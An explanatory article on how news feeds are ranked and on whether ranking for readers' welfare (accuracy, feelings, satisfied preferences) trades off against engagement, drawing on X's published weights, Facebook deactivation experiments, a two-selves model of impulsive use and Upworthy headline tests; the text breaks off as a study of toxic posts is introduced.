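# Ranking news for readers' welfare or for engagement: trade-offs and how to measure them

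## How news feeds are ranked and what the comparison claims

A news feed is a scrolling list of items that a computer program selects and orders, usually separately for each reader and visit. Much of the world's news now reaches people this way. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news. Of 97,520 people surveyed in 48 markets, 54% had used them for news in the past week, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps, according to AdNews' *Social media overtakes TV and news websites as top news source* (2026).

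Most feeds put first the items that a reader is most likely to click, read, share or comment on. These recorded actions are called engagement. Critics argue that ranking for readers' welfare would produce a different feed that serves readers better but gets less engagement. Welfare here means how well readers fare because of the feed on stated outcomes, such as accurate beliefs or feelings. Testing the critics' claim first requires knowing how a feed is produced and which part of that process would change.

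### From candidates to a sorted list

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because the company has published much of its code. When a reader opens the "For You" page, the system gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates in the 2025 version, some from accounts the reader follows and some from other accounts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

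A model then estimates how likely this reader is to take each of a set of actions on each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the description of its May release, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The models can be elaborate, but much of the information they use is simple. In *Ranking by Engagement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) explains that two of the best predictors are often how much this reader engaged with similar items before and how much other readers engaged with this item.

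Next the system has to turn fifteen probabilities into one number by which it can sort. The formula that does this is the value function, and in its usual form it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

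Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the reader's predicted behaviour stays the same. In an invented example, a reader has a 1% chance of replying to a report on a city budget, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. For a protest photograph, the chances are 0.2%, 5% and 20%. With the 2023 weights, the report scores 0.205 and the photograph 0.177, so the report ranks first. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0, as X did in the weights it published in August 2026, and leaving the other two unchanged lowers the report's score to 0.12 and the photograph's to 0.16, which puts the photograph first.

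The most important distinction for any welfare feed is the one Li and Gao draw between predicting what a reader will do and setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform. A platform can therefore change what its feed favours by altering a weight or adding a new prediction to the sum, without changing the rest of the ranking system.

Weights can also be negative. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a post that a reader will probably dislike ranks lower. Platforms adjust weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by an X user named Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, when a like had a weight of 0.708. A study that compares a new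 feed with "the X algorithm" therefore compares it with the version that ran during the study.

After sorting posts, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears, so that one account does not fill the page, and runs a final check for spam and violent material. Meta describes a similar sequence for Facebook, in which the system collects the available posts, reads thousands of signals about them, makes predictions, computes a relevance score, and then avoids showing several posts in a row from the same group or page. When there are very many items, a model that needs less computation narrows them down first. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, such a model picks about 1,000 videos, and only the top 200 get a full relevance score.

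Outsiders can see only part of how feeds are ranked. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 code where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that the company had left out, and the parts that decide filtering and ranking were the hardest to inspect. Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian trade press article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that X added its working weights and filter code to the public release on 13 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires less disclosure than this. Platforms must explain their main ranking parameters in plain language, and the largest must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is the simplest way to meet the second requirement.

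### Who runs the feed, and for what

Three kinds of feed carry news, and their owners want different things from them.

On a social feed, news appears among family photographs, jokes and advertisements, and the company did not commission it. The company earns most of its money from advertising, so it needs people to return. It also needs people to keep posting without pay, and advertisers, app stores and regulators to stay satisfied. Cunningham, who has written at length about platforms' motives, says that executives care most about whether people keep coming back in the long run, known as retention, and treat engagement as a means to it.

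A news app or aggregator such as Google News carries only news, but from many publishers. It has no editorial line of its own, and personalized ranking is its main product. Published tests of such services have mostly reported click-through rates, the share of displayed items that readers open.

A publisher's front page carries the publisher's own journalism. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes the front page of Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, which sells subscriptions and states its mission as strengthening democracy and free speech. Editors place the first four articles by hand, plus three or four further down. They also choose the pool from which an algorithm fills the rest, up to 90% of the page. The algorithm scores each article from 0 to 100, with popularity weighted at 50%, recency at 25%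 and click-through rate at 25%. In a test that began in late 2023, the newspaper gave 20% of the score to a prediction of what the individual subscriber would want and scaled the other weights down.

Clicks made up three quarters of Aftenposten's automatic score before any personalization, because popularity and click-through rate both come from readers' clicks. The newspaper and X therefore can't be sorted simply into "ranked for the public good" and "ranked for engagement". Editors' values enter Aftenposten's ranking through the hand-placed articles, the pool, and journalists' importance rating of each article, which feeds into the recency score. A publisher building a welfare feed would start from a page that already includes such judgments, while a social platform would have to add them.

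### What a platform can measure

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures such as clicks, satisfaction and time on the app into six kinds, whereas public argument about feeds tends to treat them as one thing. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. It pairs what the participants agreed on with public evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. It is the closest thing to a record of industry practice, though readers cannot check the private experiments behind some of its statements.

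| Kind of metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a reader keeps choosing to come back | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | Something a reader does with an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same whoever is reading | Source reliability, toxicity, clickbait |
| Item-level survey | A reader's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
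| User-level survey | A reader's answer about overall experience, mood or attitudes | Satisfaction with the platform |
| User control | A setting with which a reader changes what the feed will show | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

A platform can use item-level surveys directly in its value function. It asks a small random sample of readers about a small sample of items, trains a model on their answers, and then predicts what any reader would say about any item, just as it predicts clicks. User controls are harder to build on because, on most platforms, only a few per cent of people use any control beyond the follow button. Some designers are trying to change that. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets readers inspect and change how it works.

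The claim that a platform "maximises" one of these metrics is still ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it might do so. The top level is the metrics a company or team uses to judge its overall performance, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is goals for a team's work over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout, a group of users who did not get the new features. The third is the metrics used to decide whether a single change goes live, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The bottom level is the predictions in the value function.

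Executives and teams at the same company can pursue different goals. Executives may want people to still be using the product next year, while a team drops a promising change because clicks dipped in a ten-day test. Cunningham says teams often get short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. These goals can conflict. In 2012, YouTube moved from ranking for clicks to ranking for a mix of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks fell at first while retention rose in the long run. A critic who says YouTube maximised engagement and an engineer who says it maximised retention could therefore both have been right.

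### A matter of degree

No large platform ranks by engagement alone. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and an author of the workshop paper, said in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that nobody had done so since about 2014 or 2015. Meta says Facebook's ranking uses more than 100 prediction models. Some predict how likely a reader is to find a post worth their time or a linked news article informative. A predicted angry reaction lowers a post's ranking.

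The critics' description can still be accurate. Ravi Iyer, Stray's co-author and a former Meta employee, said in the same interview that engagement terms had always dominated the ranking and still did. But the "engagement feed" in a field test is normally the platform's full production feed, which already includes clickbait penalties and survey predictions, and the welfare feed moves further in that direction. A small difference between the two may mean that welfare ranking achieves little, or equally that the platform had already made the easy improvements.

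### Four claims inside one

The popular claim that a welfare feed would be better for readers and worse for business bundles together four statements, and each can be true or false without the next:

1. The two feeds show readers different items.
2. Readers fare differently as a result.
3. Engagement falls under the welfare feed.
4. The fall lasts.

Two ranking rules do not always show readers different items. In the experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feed to favour, and the order of the re-ranked posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feed. Li and Gao tested a milder change by putting X's 2026 weights into their reconstruction of the 2023 system. The new order correlated with the old at 0.995, although single pairs of posts can still swap places, as in the example above. They also simulated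 a rule that holds a post back unless it is predicted to draw enough replies and quotes, and the top tenth of posts stayed the same. Since readers mostly see the top of a feed, a tester should check how much the two lists differ before looking for any effect on people.

Determining whether readers fare differently requires evidence about the readers themselves, not just the items they are shown. For example, a feed with fewer unreliable sources won't change beliefs if readers were already skipping those sources. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often shift what people say they have encountered on a platform, but seldom shift broad measures such as general well-being enough to detect.

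Ranking news for readers' welfare does not always reduce engagement, though most people expect it to. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a very large test, published in 2021, in which Japan's most popular news app recommended only high-quality articles to one group of readers. Its researchers were studying advertising, and they found a higher click-through rate and more sales in that group. In Li and Gao's simulation, expected engagement per view rose by about 17% at one setting of their rule, though simulated readers are weaker evidence than real ones. If engagement does not fall, there is no trade-off, and the open question is why the platform had not already made the change.

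When a platform ranks for quality, the loss in engagement may be temporary. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the holdout group. Facebook did the reverse, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues cite both cases, which come from a book interview and from leaked or reported internal material. The details are therefore thin, but they are enough to show that a two-week launch test can be misleading about even the direction of the long-run effect.

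### The case for ranking by engagement

Platforms have evidence that ranking for engagement increases use. Several told the 2024 workshop that users they had kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. Cunningham puts the usual gain in daily active users from engagement ranking at between 1% and 9%. News services have seen similar gains from better prediction. In a 2010 test at Google News with 10,000 users, which Holzleitner and colleagues describe, an improved model of readers' interests raised clicks on the recommended items by 30%. Total clicks on the home page did not rise, so the recommendations had drawn readers away from other parts of the page, but people visited the site 14% more often.

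Stray argues from such figures that someone who comes back to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. A feed also has to select posts somehow, because nobody can read 1,700 of them, and clicks are plentiful while survey answers are scarce. Engineers who distrust quality scores add that what people do reveals what they want, and that it is paternalistic for a company to overrule it.

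This is a good argument against the idea that engagement ranking simply tricks readers, but it is weaker for news than for most of what a feed carries. Cunningham notes that engagement measures immediate appeal, which works for a joke or a picture because people can judge those on the spot. Readers usually can't tell whether a headline is true when they click, so a feed ranked by predicted clicks will favour the most intriguing claims, true or false. Readers who feel misled may eventually leave, and the harm would then show up in retention, but a reader who never learns that a story was false has no reason to leave.

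## Deciding what counts as the reader's welfare

If welfare includes knowledge, a false story harms readers as soon as they believe it, even if they never find out it is false, but it may do them no harm if only feelings count. A tester has to define welfare before choosing any measure, because the definition determines which of two feeds is better.

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three families of theories. Hedonists define well-being as the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists define it as getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Social scientists also ask people how satisfied they are with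 their lives, and economists ask what a service is worth to them in money. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a review by researchers from universities, platforms and civil society, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) found little consensus on how to define well-being.

### Five possible targets

**Satisfied desires.** Most feed designers already assume some version of the view that readers are better off when their desires are satisfied. In the usual account, the system improves people's welfare by working out what they prefer and recommending it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare are connected, and relies on economic theories that later work in psychology and philosophy has contradicted.

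Imagine a reader who clicks on celebrity divorces, asks for more local politics in a survey, and wishes they cared more about foreign affairs. The clicks are a revealed preference, the survey answer is a stated preference, and the wish is an ideal preference. The reader's feed would differ depending on which of these it satisfied. According to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), which summarises an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, watching people's choices cannot reveal what they want or what is best for them.

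Readers cannot ask for news of an event they have not heard about, and they may want something only because they believe something false. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) therefore suggests aiming at "informed and deliberative preferences", roughly what people would want after learning more and thinking it over. This is attractive in principle, but the tester must estimate a preference that the reader does not yet have.

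If welfare means how readers feel, a tester can measure it often and cheaply by asking people how sad, angry or anxious they have felt. The standard objection to treating feelings as the whole of welfare is the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), most people are averse to using it, mainly because they want to do things and not merely seem to do them. A similar objection applies to a feed of cheerful, invented news, which could make readers feel good while misinforming them.

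Hedonists can reply that false beliefs usually cause pain later. Someone who wrongly believes the tap water is safe, for example, may fall ill. This reply works only if the tester follows people long enough to see the illness, which a mood survey after two weeks would miss. Desire theorists have an easier answer, because they hold that a desire is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels. So a reader who wants to know the truth loses something by believing a false story, even if they never discover the mistake.

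If readers' welfare includes having accurate beliefs, a news quiz can measure them, but someone has to decide which facts to test. A feed could raise scores on a quiz about football transfers while leaving readers unaware of a change in their own taxes. As Stray and colleagues note, a rule against false information does not determine which true information a feed should select. One possible rule they mention is to show readers an item if they have expressed interest in the topic, if the events affect their lives, or if they could help someone by knowing about the events. As of 2022, nobody had turned such ideas into a working algorithm.

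Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent." People weigh health, work, friends and knowledge for themselves, so the tester doesn't have to choose the weights. But a news feed is a small part of anyone's life, so even a real improvement may be too small to detect in the answers. People can also be satisfied with their lives while being badly misinformed.

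Economists put a money value on a service by asking what people would pay to keep it or accept to give it up. This single figure covers everything users care about, including benefits that researchers didn't think to list. But it gives more weight to people with more money, and it assumes that users know how the service affects them. Comparing two feeds requires the difference between the values people put on each, whereas most studies value a whole platform.

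A money value can also mislead when one person's use affects other people. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real money at stake. By the standard measure, the platforms made students better off, but the estimate turned negative once the researchers counted the effects on people who do not use them. Some active users wanted to be on the platform as long as others were, but would have preferred that it did not exist.

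### A sad report, a soothing falsehood and a fair report that angers one side

These targets conflict most sharply over news, because important news is often bad. Take three invented items:

- A hospital report shows that errors at a local hospital led to several deaths. It is true and important, and it makes readers sad.
- A water story falsely claims that the town's polluted water is safe again. Readers feel relieved.
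- A court report gives a fair account of a ruling on a disputed election. It informs everyone, angers supporters of the losing side and mildly pleases supporters of the winning side.

Suppose the tester scores each item's effect on the accuracy of readers' beliefs and on their feelings, from −10 to +10, and combines the two:

W = a × accuracy + (1 − a) × feelings

Here W is the item's welfare score and a is the share of the weight given to accuracy. The table lists invented effects and the resulting scores at two values of a.

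| Item | Accuracy | Feelings | W at a = 0.4 | W at a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report | +6 | −4 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Water story | −5 | +3 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Court report, losing side's supporters | +3 | −5 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Court report, winning side's supporters | +3 | +1 | +1.8 | +2.2 |

If only feelings count, the false water story comes first for everybody. If only accuracy counts, the hospital report comes first and the water story last. The hospital report overtakes the water story when accuracy gets about 39% of the weight. Until someone chooses the weight a, "ranked for welfare" does not specify an order.

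At a = 0.4, supporters of the winning side see the court report at the top, while supporters of the losing side see it at the bottom, below a false story. A feed that personalises welfare in this way would hide news of the ruling from the people most likely to dispute it. With these numbers, the two sides get the same order only when accuracy has more than five eighths of the weight.

A minimum level can prevent some of this more simply than a weight can. If the tester excludes any item that makes readers' beliefs less accurate, the water story is removed whatever the value of a. But the hospital report can still rank below pleasant trivia, so the tester also needs weights.

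How long the tester tracks welfare matters too. Sadness about the hospital may last an evening, but the knowledge may last for years and may lead a reader to choose another hospital or press for changes at this one. Stray and colleagues make the similar point that entertaining items may meet a short-term need while informative items bring longer-term benefits. A test that measures mood only on the same evening will tend to favour feeds with less bad news. Anyone who adds news to a feed, as one arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge field experiment did, therefore needs to measure both what people know and how they feel.

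### One group of people, several verdicts

Economists have measured several of these outcomes in the same people. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each person how much money they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of those who asked for less than $102, paid them to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group.

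People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their subjective well-being, an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD, and the polarisation of their views on political issues fell by 0.16 SD.

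People who left Facebook reported feeling slightly better, but they knew less about the news. If a tester takes a weighted sum of the two effects in standard deviations (SD), leaving Facebook is a net gain when news knowledge gets less than about 32% of the weight, and a net loss when it gets more. This calculation still involves a judgment, because one SD of quiz performance may not matter as much to a person as one SD of well-being.

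The fall in polarisation may be good for the country, but it is not obviously good for the person whose views became more moderate. It might also have happened partly because people knew less news. Anyone who counts both lower polarisation and higher knowledge as benefits should expect the two to conflict in some experiments.

Measured in money, Facebook appeared to benefit its users. The median user asked for $100 to go without it for four weeks, and the average was $180. Yet those who left felt a little better on average. Users may have misjudged Facebook's effect on them. They may also have valued things that a well-being index misses, such as news, groups or contact with distant friends. And leaving while all one's friends stay may be worse than leaving together, which is the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe.

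The experiment gives some support to the idea that users misjudged Facebook's value to them. After four weeks away, people valued it up to 14% less, and they kept using it less after the payments stopped. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual money measures may overstate what users gain. Still, most of the value people placed on Facebook remained. The results also leave out people who asked for $102 or more, who may have had the most to lose.

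Later evidence supports the finding on feelings. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports two experiments run before the 2020 US election, which compared people who deactivated for six weeks with people who deactivated only for the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group, by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. These are small effects from removing a whole platform. None of these experiments tested a different ranking, so they cannot show what a feed ranked for welfare would do, but they show how much the assessment of a single change can depend on the outcome chosen as the target.

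### Is it paternalistic?

The engineers' complaint that quality scores are paternalistic also has a basis in political theory. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, explains that in liberal theories of democracy, citizens decide for themselves what information they need. Editors' judgments about what people ought to know are therefore open to dispute. On this view, it can be fine for citizens to choose mostly cat videos and celebrity news, provided they choose freely and can learn what they need before an election.

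Part of the answer is that ranking by clicks, like ranking for welfare, is somebody's decision about what to show. The liberal argument is for respecting free choices, but an impulsive click on a list ordered by a company is weak evidence of a free choice. Helberger makes the liberal case only on the condition that the system identifies what readers really want and doesn't manipulate them.

The charge of paternalism is stronger against some targets than others. It is hard to call a feed paternalistic if it is built on readers' stated or ideal preferences, is meant to give them what they say they want, and lets them change it. But a feed built on accuracy can override a reader who has knowingly chosen comforting stories. A tester who chooses accuracy should admit the paternalism and defend it, for instance by pointing to the harm a false belief about medicine could do.

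Stray and colleagues give an example in which respecting a person's choice is especially hard. A platform may be able to infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research may indicate that dieting videos harm such people. Is it then acceptable, or even obligatory, to withhold the videos the person has asked for? "Always respect the choice" and "always prevent the harm" are both simple rules, but few people would accept either in every case.

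Giving readers controls reduces the problem without removing it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research service that emails subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change the ratings at any time. The team that built POPROX worried that more control might leave subscribers with less informative news. It also found no straightforward way to combine declared interests with clicks, and still relied largely on checking the results by hand. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make users more satisfied, so satisfaction with a control doesn't prove that it works.

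### Who sets the weights?

Someone has to choose the weights in a measure of readers' welfare, such as 60% for accuracy. On a social platform, this is usually the company, which also earns money from the feed. On a newspaper's site, it may be an editor, whose readers at least know what kind of paper they are reading. Researchers who run their own experiment choose the weights for it.

Stray and colleagues treat the question as unsolved. They drew up a list of values with help from about 40 people at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities, media and civil society bodies. The participants picked a type of system, such as social media or a news aggregator, rated how much each value mattered for it, and then discussed the list in small groups. Most feeds are designed with less consultation than this, but the participants were professionals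 with an interest in recommender systems, not a sample of readers.

Ranking by engagement also involves a choice of weights, since it gives accuracy no weight except where accurate stories happen to attract clicks. Stating a weight openly at least lets other people object to it. A tester can also rely less on any one person's judgment by calculating the result over a range of weights. If the new feed improves both accuracy and feelings, it is better at every weight, so nobody needs to agree on one. If one improves and the other worsens, as in the Facebook experiment, the tester can report the weight at which the comparison reverses and let readers of the study apply their own.

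### The reader's welfare and the public's

News also benefits people who never read it. When a newspaper exposes corruption in a city council, residents who missed the story benefit if the council changes its behaviour. Someone who reads the article may only find it unpleasant. Ranking purely for that reader's welfare could therefore take attention away from reporting that benefits other people.

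In *Between personal and public interest*, Møller finds that journalism's shared norms repeatedly conflict with commercial pressure as newsrooms adopt new technology. Higley and colleagues describe a similar conflict between engagement and the duty to inform in the design of their newsletter. That conflict would remain if they replaced engagement with readers' welfare, since making readers happier does not always make them better-informed citizens.

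What the public needs from a feed depends in turn on one's theory of democracy. Helberger distinguishes four kinds of news recommender:

- A **liberal** recommender follows readers' own interests, adds major political issues around elections, and leaves them free to choose how it works. Some liberal theorists ask the news only to work like a burglar alarm that alerts people to acute problems.
- A **participatory** recommender tries to produce active citizens. It puts forward political news and background that people should know, represents the main viewpoints in proportion, and can use emotional stories to get people involved.
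- A **deliberative** recommender confronts readers with views they have not considered. It represents groups equally, and prefers a calm, rational tone.
- A **critical** recommender gives prominence to marginalised voices and may be deliberately provocative.

A deliberative feed could show the court report especially to supporters of the losing side, along with the best arguments on both sides. The personalised welfare feed did the reverse at a = 0.4. A participatory feed might show them the report even if it made them angry, provided the anger led them to take part in politics. A liberal feed would decide largely by their interests, though a disputed election would probably count as something everyone should hear about. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender.

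Measuring readers' welfare and the public's interest separately is clearer than widening "welfare" to include both, because a single score would hide conflicts between them. A tester can then report that a feed made its readers feel better but left them less informed about an election, and an editor can decide whether that is acceptable. The experiment will still miss some effects on the public, because it surveys readers but not the neighbours who benefit from what readers do.

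### Writing the target down before the test

A tester cannot wait for the results to settle these disagreements. With five outcomes and no agreed weights, supporters of almost any feed could find one on which it did well. *What are you optimizing for?* describes how platforms usually set a goal: they name an outcome, turn it into a metric, and use that metric to adjust the ranking. A test of a welfare feed needs three more decisions, all of them made before anyone sees the data:

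1. **Outcomes and timing.** State which aspects of readers' welfare the test will measure, how and when. List outcomes for the public separately.
2. **Weights.** State how much each outcome counts in the overall score, who decided, and what range of other weights the analysis will try.
3. **Minimum levels.** State which losses the feed must not cause, however large its gains elsewhere.

For example, a news app's team might measure news knowledge and negative affect (sadness, anger and anxiety) after eight weeks. It might give knowledge 60% of the weight and negative affect 40%, and require that knowledge does not fall. Suppose one new feed raises knowledge by 0.04 SD and negative affect by 0.03 SD. Its score is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.012. Another feed lowers knowledge by 0.02 SD and negative affect by 0.10 SD, for a score of 0.028. The second feed scores higher but fails because it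 lowers knowledge. If the team had decided on the knowledge requirement after seeing these results, it could have made either feed the winner.

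## Why more engagement can mean less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a longer visit doesn't necessarily mean a better one, even when the platform only wants to make its readers happy. A longer visit would normally suggest a better one because readers choose what to open and when to stop.

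They compare such a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move it away. A host who looks only at how many chips were eaten will refill the bowl either way.

### A reader with two selves

The model divides each reader into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the feed at all. The reader's welfare is whatever the reflective self gets out of the visit. Four numbers describe the situation:

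- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without stopping to decide.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the reader could do in the time that one item takes.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. The reader sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is therefore

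1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each of these items is worth v to the reader and takes up time worth W, so the first phase adds (v − W)/(1 − q) to the reader's welfare.

The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. The reader would now like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. The chance of seeing at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which gives

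p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

These extra items have no value to the reflective self, and each still costs W. Adding the two phases together gives the expected length of a session and the reader's expected utility, the economists' term for how much better off the visit leaves someone:

Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the reader doesn't open the feed.

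Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the items become more gripping while nothing else changes.

| p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, sessions grow by 40% while the reader loses 80% of the benefit. The longest session this reader will accept is 15 items, at p = 5/6, where their utility is zero. A team that tracked session length would see it rise steadily until p passed 5/6, when the reader would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

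### Three changes that look the same in the data

Suppose the platform starts from the feed with p = 0, which gives 10 items and a utility of 5, and tests three changes to it.

| Change | p | q | v | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | 0 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| More pull | 0.714 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Padding | 0 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 3.75 |

All three lengthen the average session by 25%, so session length does not distinguish them. Only better content leaves the reader better off than before.

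Padding harms readers even if they never act impulsively. They stay longer because it takes longer to get what they came for, as when a publisher splits one story into ten updates with a single new fact in each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, only pull and padding can make the most engaging feed strictly worse for the reader than the best available one. In that case, the most engaging feed has either a higher p than the best one, or a higher q and a lower v.

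*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly models readers as having two utility functions, one that governs what they choose and another that determines how much they benefit.

### What the model assumes

The model defines welfare by the reflective self's judgment. It is therefore better suited to testers who want to satisfy readers' desires than to testers who want readers to have accurate beliefs. If a reader would value a comforting falsehood even after reflection, that falsehood has a high v in the model.

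The sudden exit also depends on readers being able to predict how much good a visit will do them, although they needn't know p or q. A reader who underestimates the pull of a feed with p = 0.9 will keep opening it, see 19 items per session and lose 4 units of utility each time, while the platform records its highest engagement yet. The Facebook experiment described earlier gives some reason to worry about this, since people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it.

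In the model, each item is drawn afresh from the same pool, and readers never change. Real feeds put the strongest items near the top and adjust after each visit, and readers form habits. If using a feed today makes it harder to leave tomorrow, a short test will understate the harm. The model's assumption that interest ends abruptly matters less, because Kleinberg and colleagues found that readers behaved in much the same way in a version where each item is worth a little less than the one before.

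The largest gap in this work is the lack of measurements of p, q and v for a real news feed. The model shows how engagement and welfare can diverge, but finding out how often they do requires evidence about what readers click and how it affects them.

### Negative words and clicks

The best evidence on what draws clicks to news comes from Upworthy, an American website that became popular in the early 2010s with catchy headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to different visitors at random, and compared the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

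These percentages are relative to a low base. The average headline drew 139 clicks for every 10,000 times it was shown, so one more negative word would add about three clicks. That hardly matters to a single reader, but a model trained on millions of clicks can detect such differences, and publishers can adapt their headlines accordingly.

Each test compared different wordings of the same story, so the result is about tone. It doesn't show that readers prefer a report on a disaster to one on a wedding, and ranking is closer to choosing between different stories like these.

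Words associated with sadness raised clicks, but words associated with fear or joy lowered them. The result for anger was inconclusive. These findings don't fit the common idea that anger and fear sell news, although in a more exploratory analysis, headlines that combined emotions into outrage or disapproval did get more clicks.

Moral language also lowered clicks, although earlier research had found that it helps posts spread on social media. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people click in private but share in public, where a post also shows others their values and the group they belong to. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* describes several studies in which emotional wording also made people more likely to share articles and tweets. A platform that gives shares a high weight in its value function may therefore favour different language from one that mostly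 counts clicks.

Matias, Munger and colleagues, in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, reported that Upworthy had probably not randomised its tests properly between June 2013 and January 2014, which may affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Seven research teams that had published causal findings from the data re-ran their analyses after learning of the problem (Upworthy Archive, 2024). The 2.3% figure predates the discovery, so its exact size is less certain than it seemed in 2023.

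The more important caution for welfare is that Robertson and colleagues measured clicks and make no claim about how readers felt. Someone who clicks on a grim headline about a local hospital may be acting on impulse, or may want to know whether the hospital is safe. In the model's terms, the negative word could be raising p or signalling a high v.

### What happened when researchers hid hostile posts

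To separate those possibilities, a researcher has to change what people see and then ask how they fare. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic posts, which are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and tend to make people leave a discussion. Such posts appear around news on every large social platform, though most are not news items themselves.

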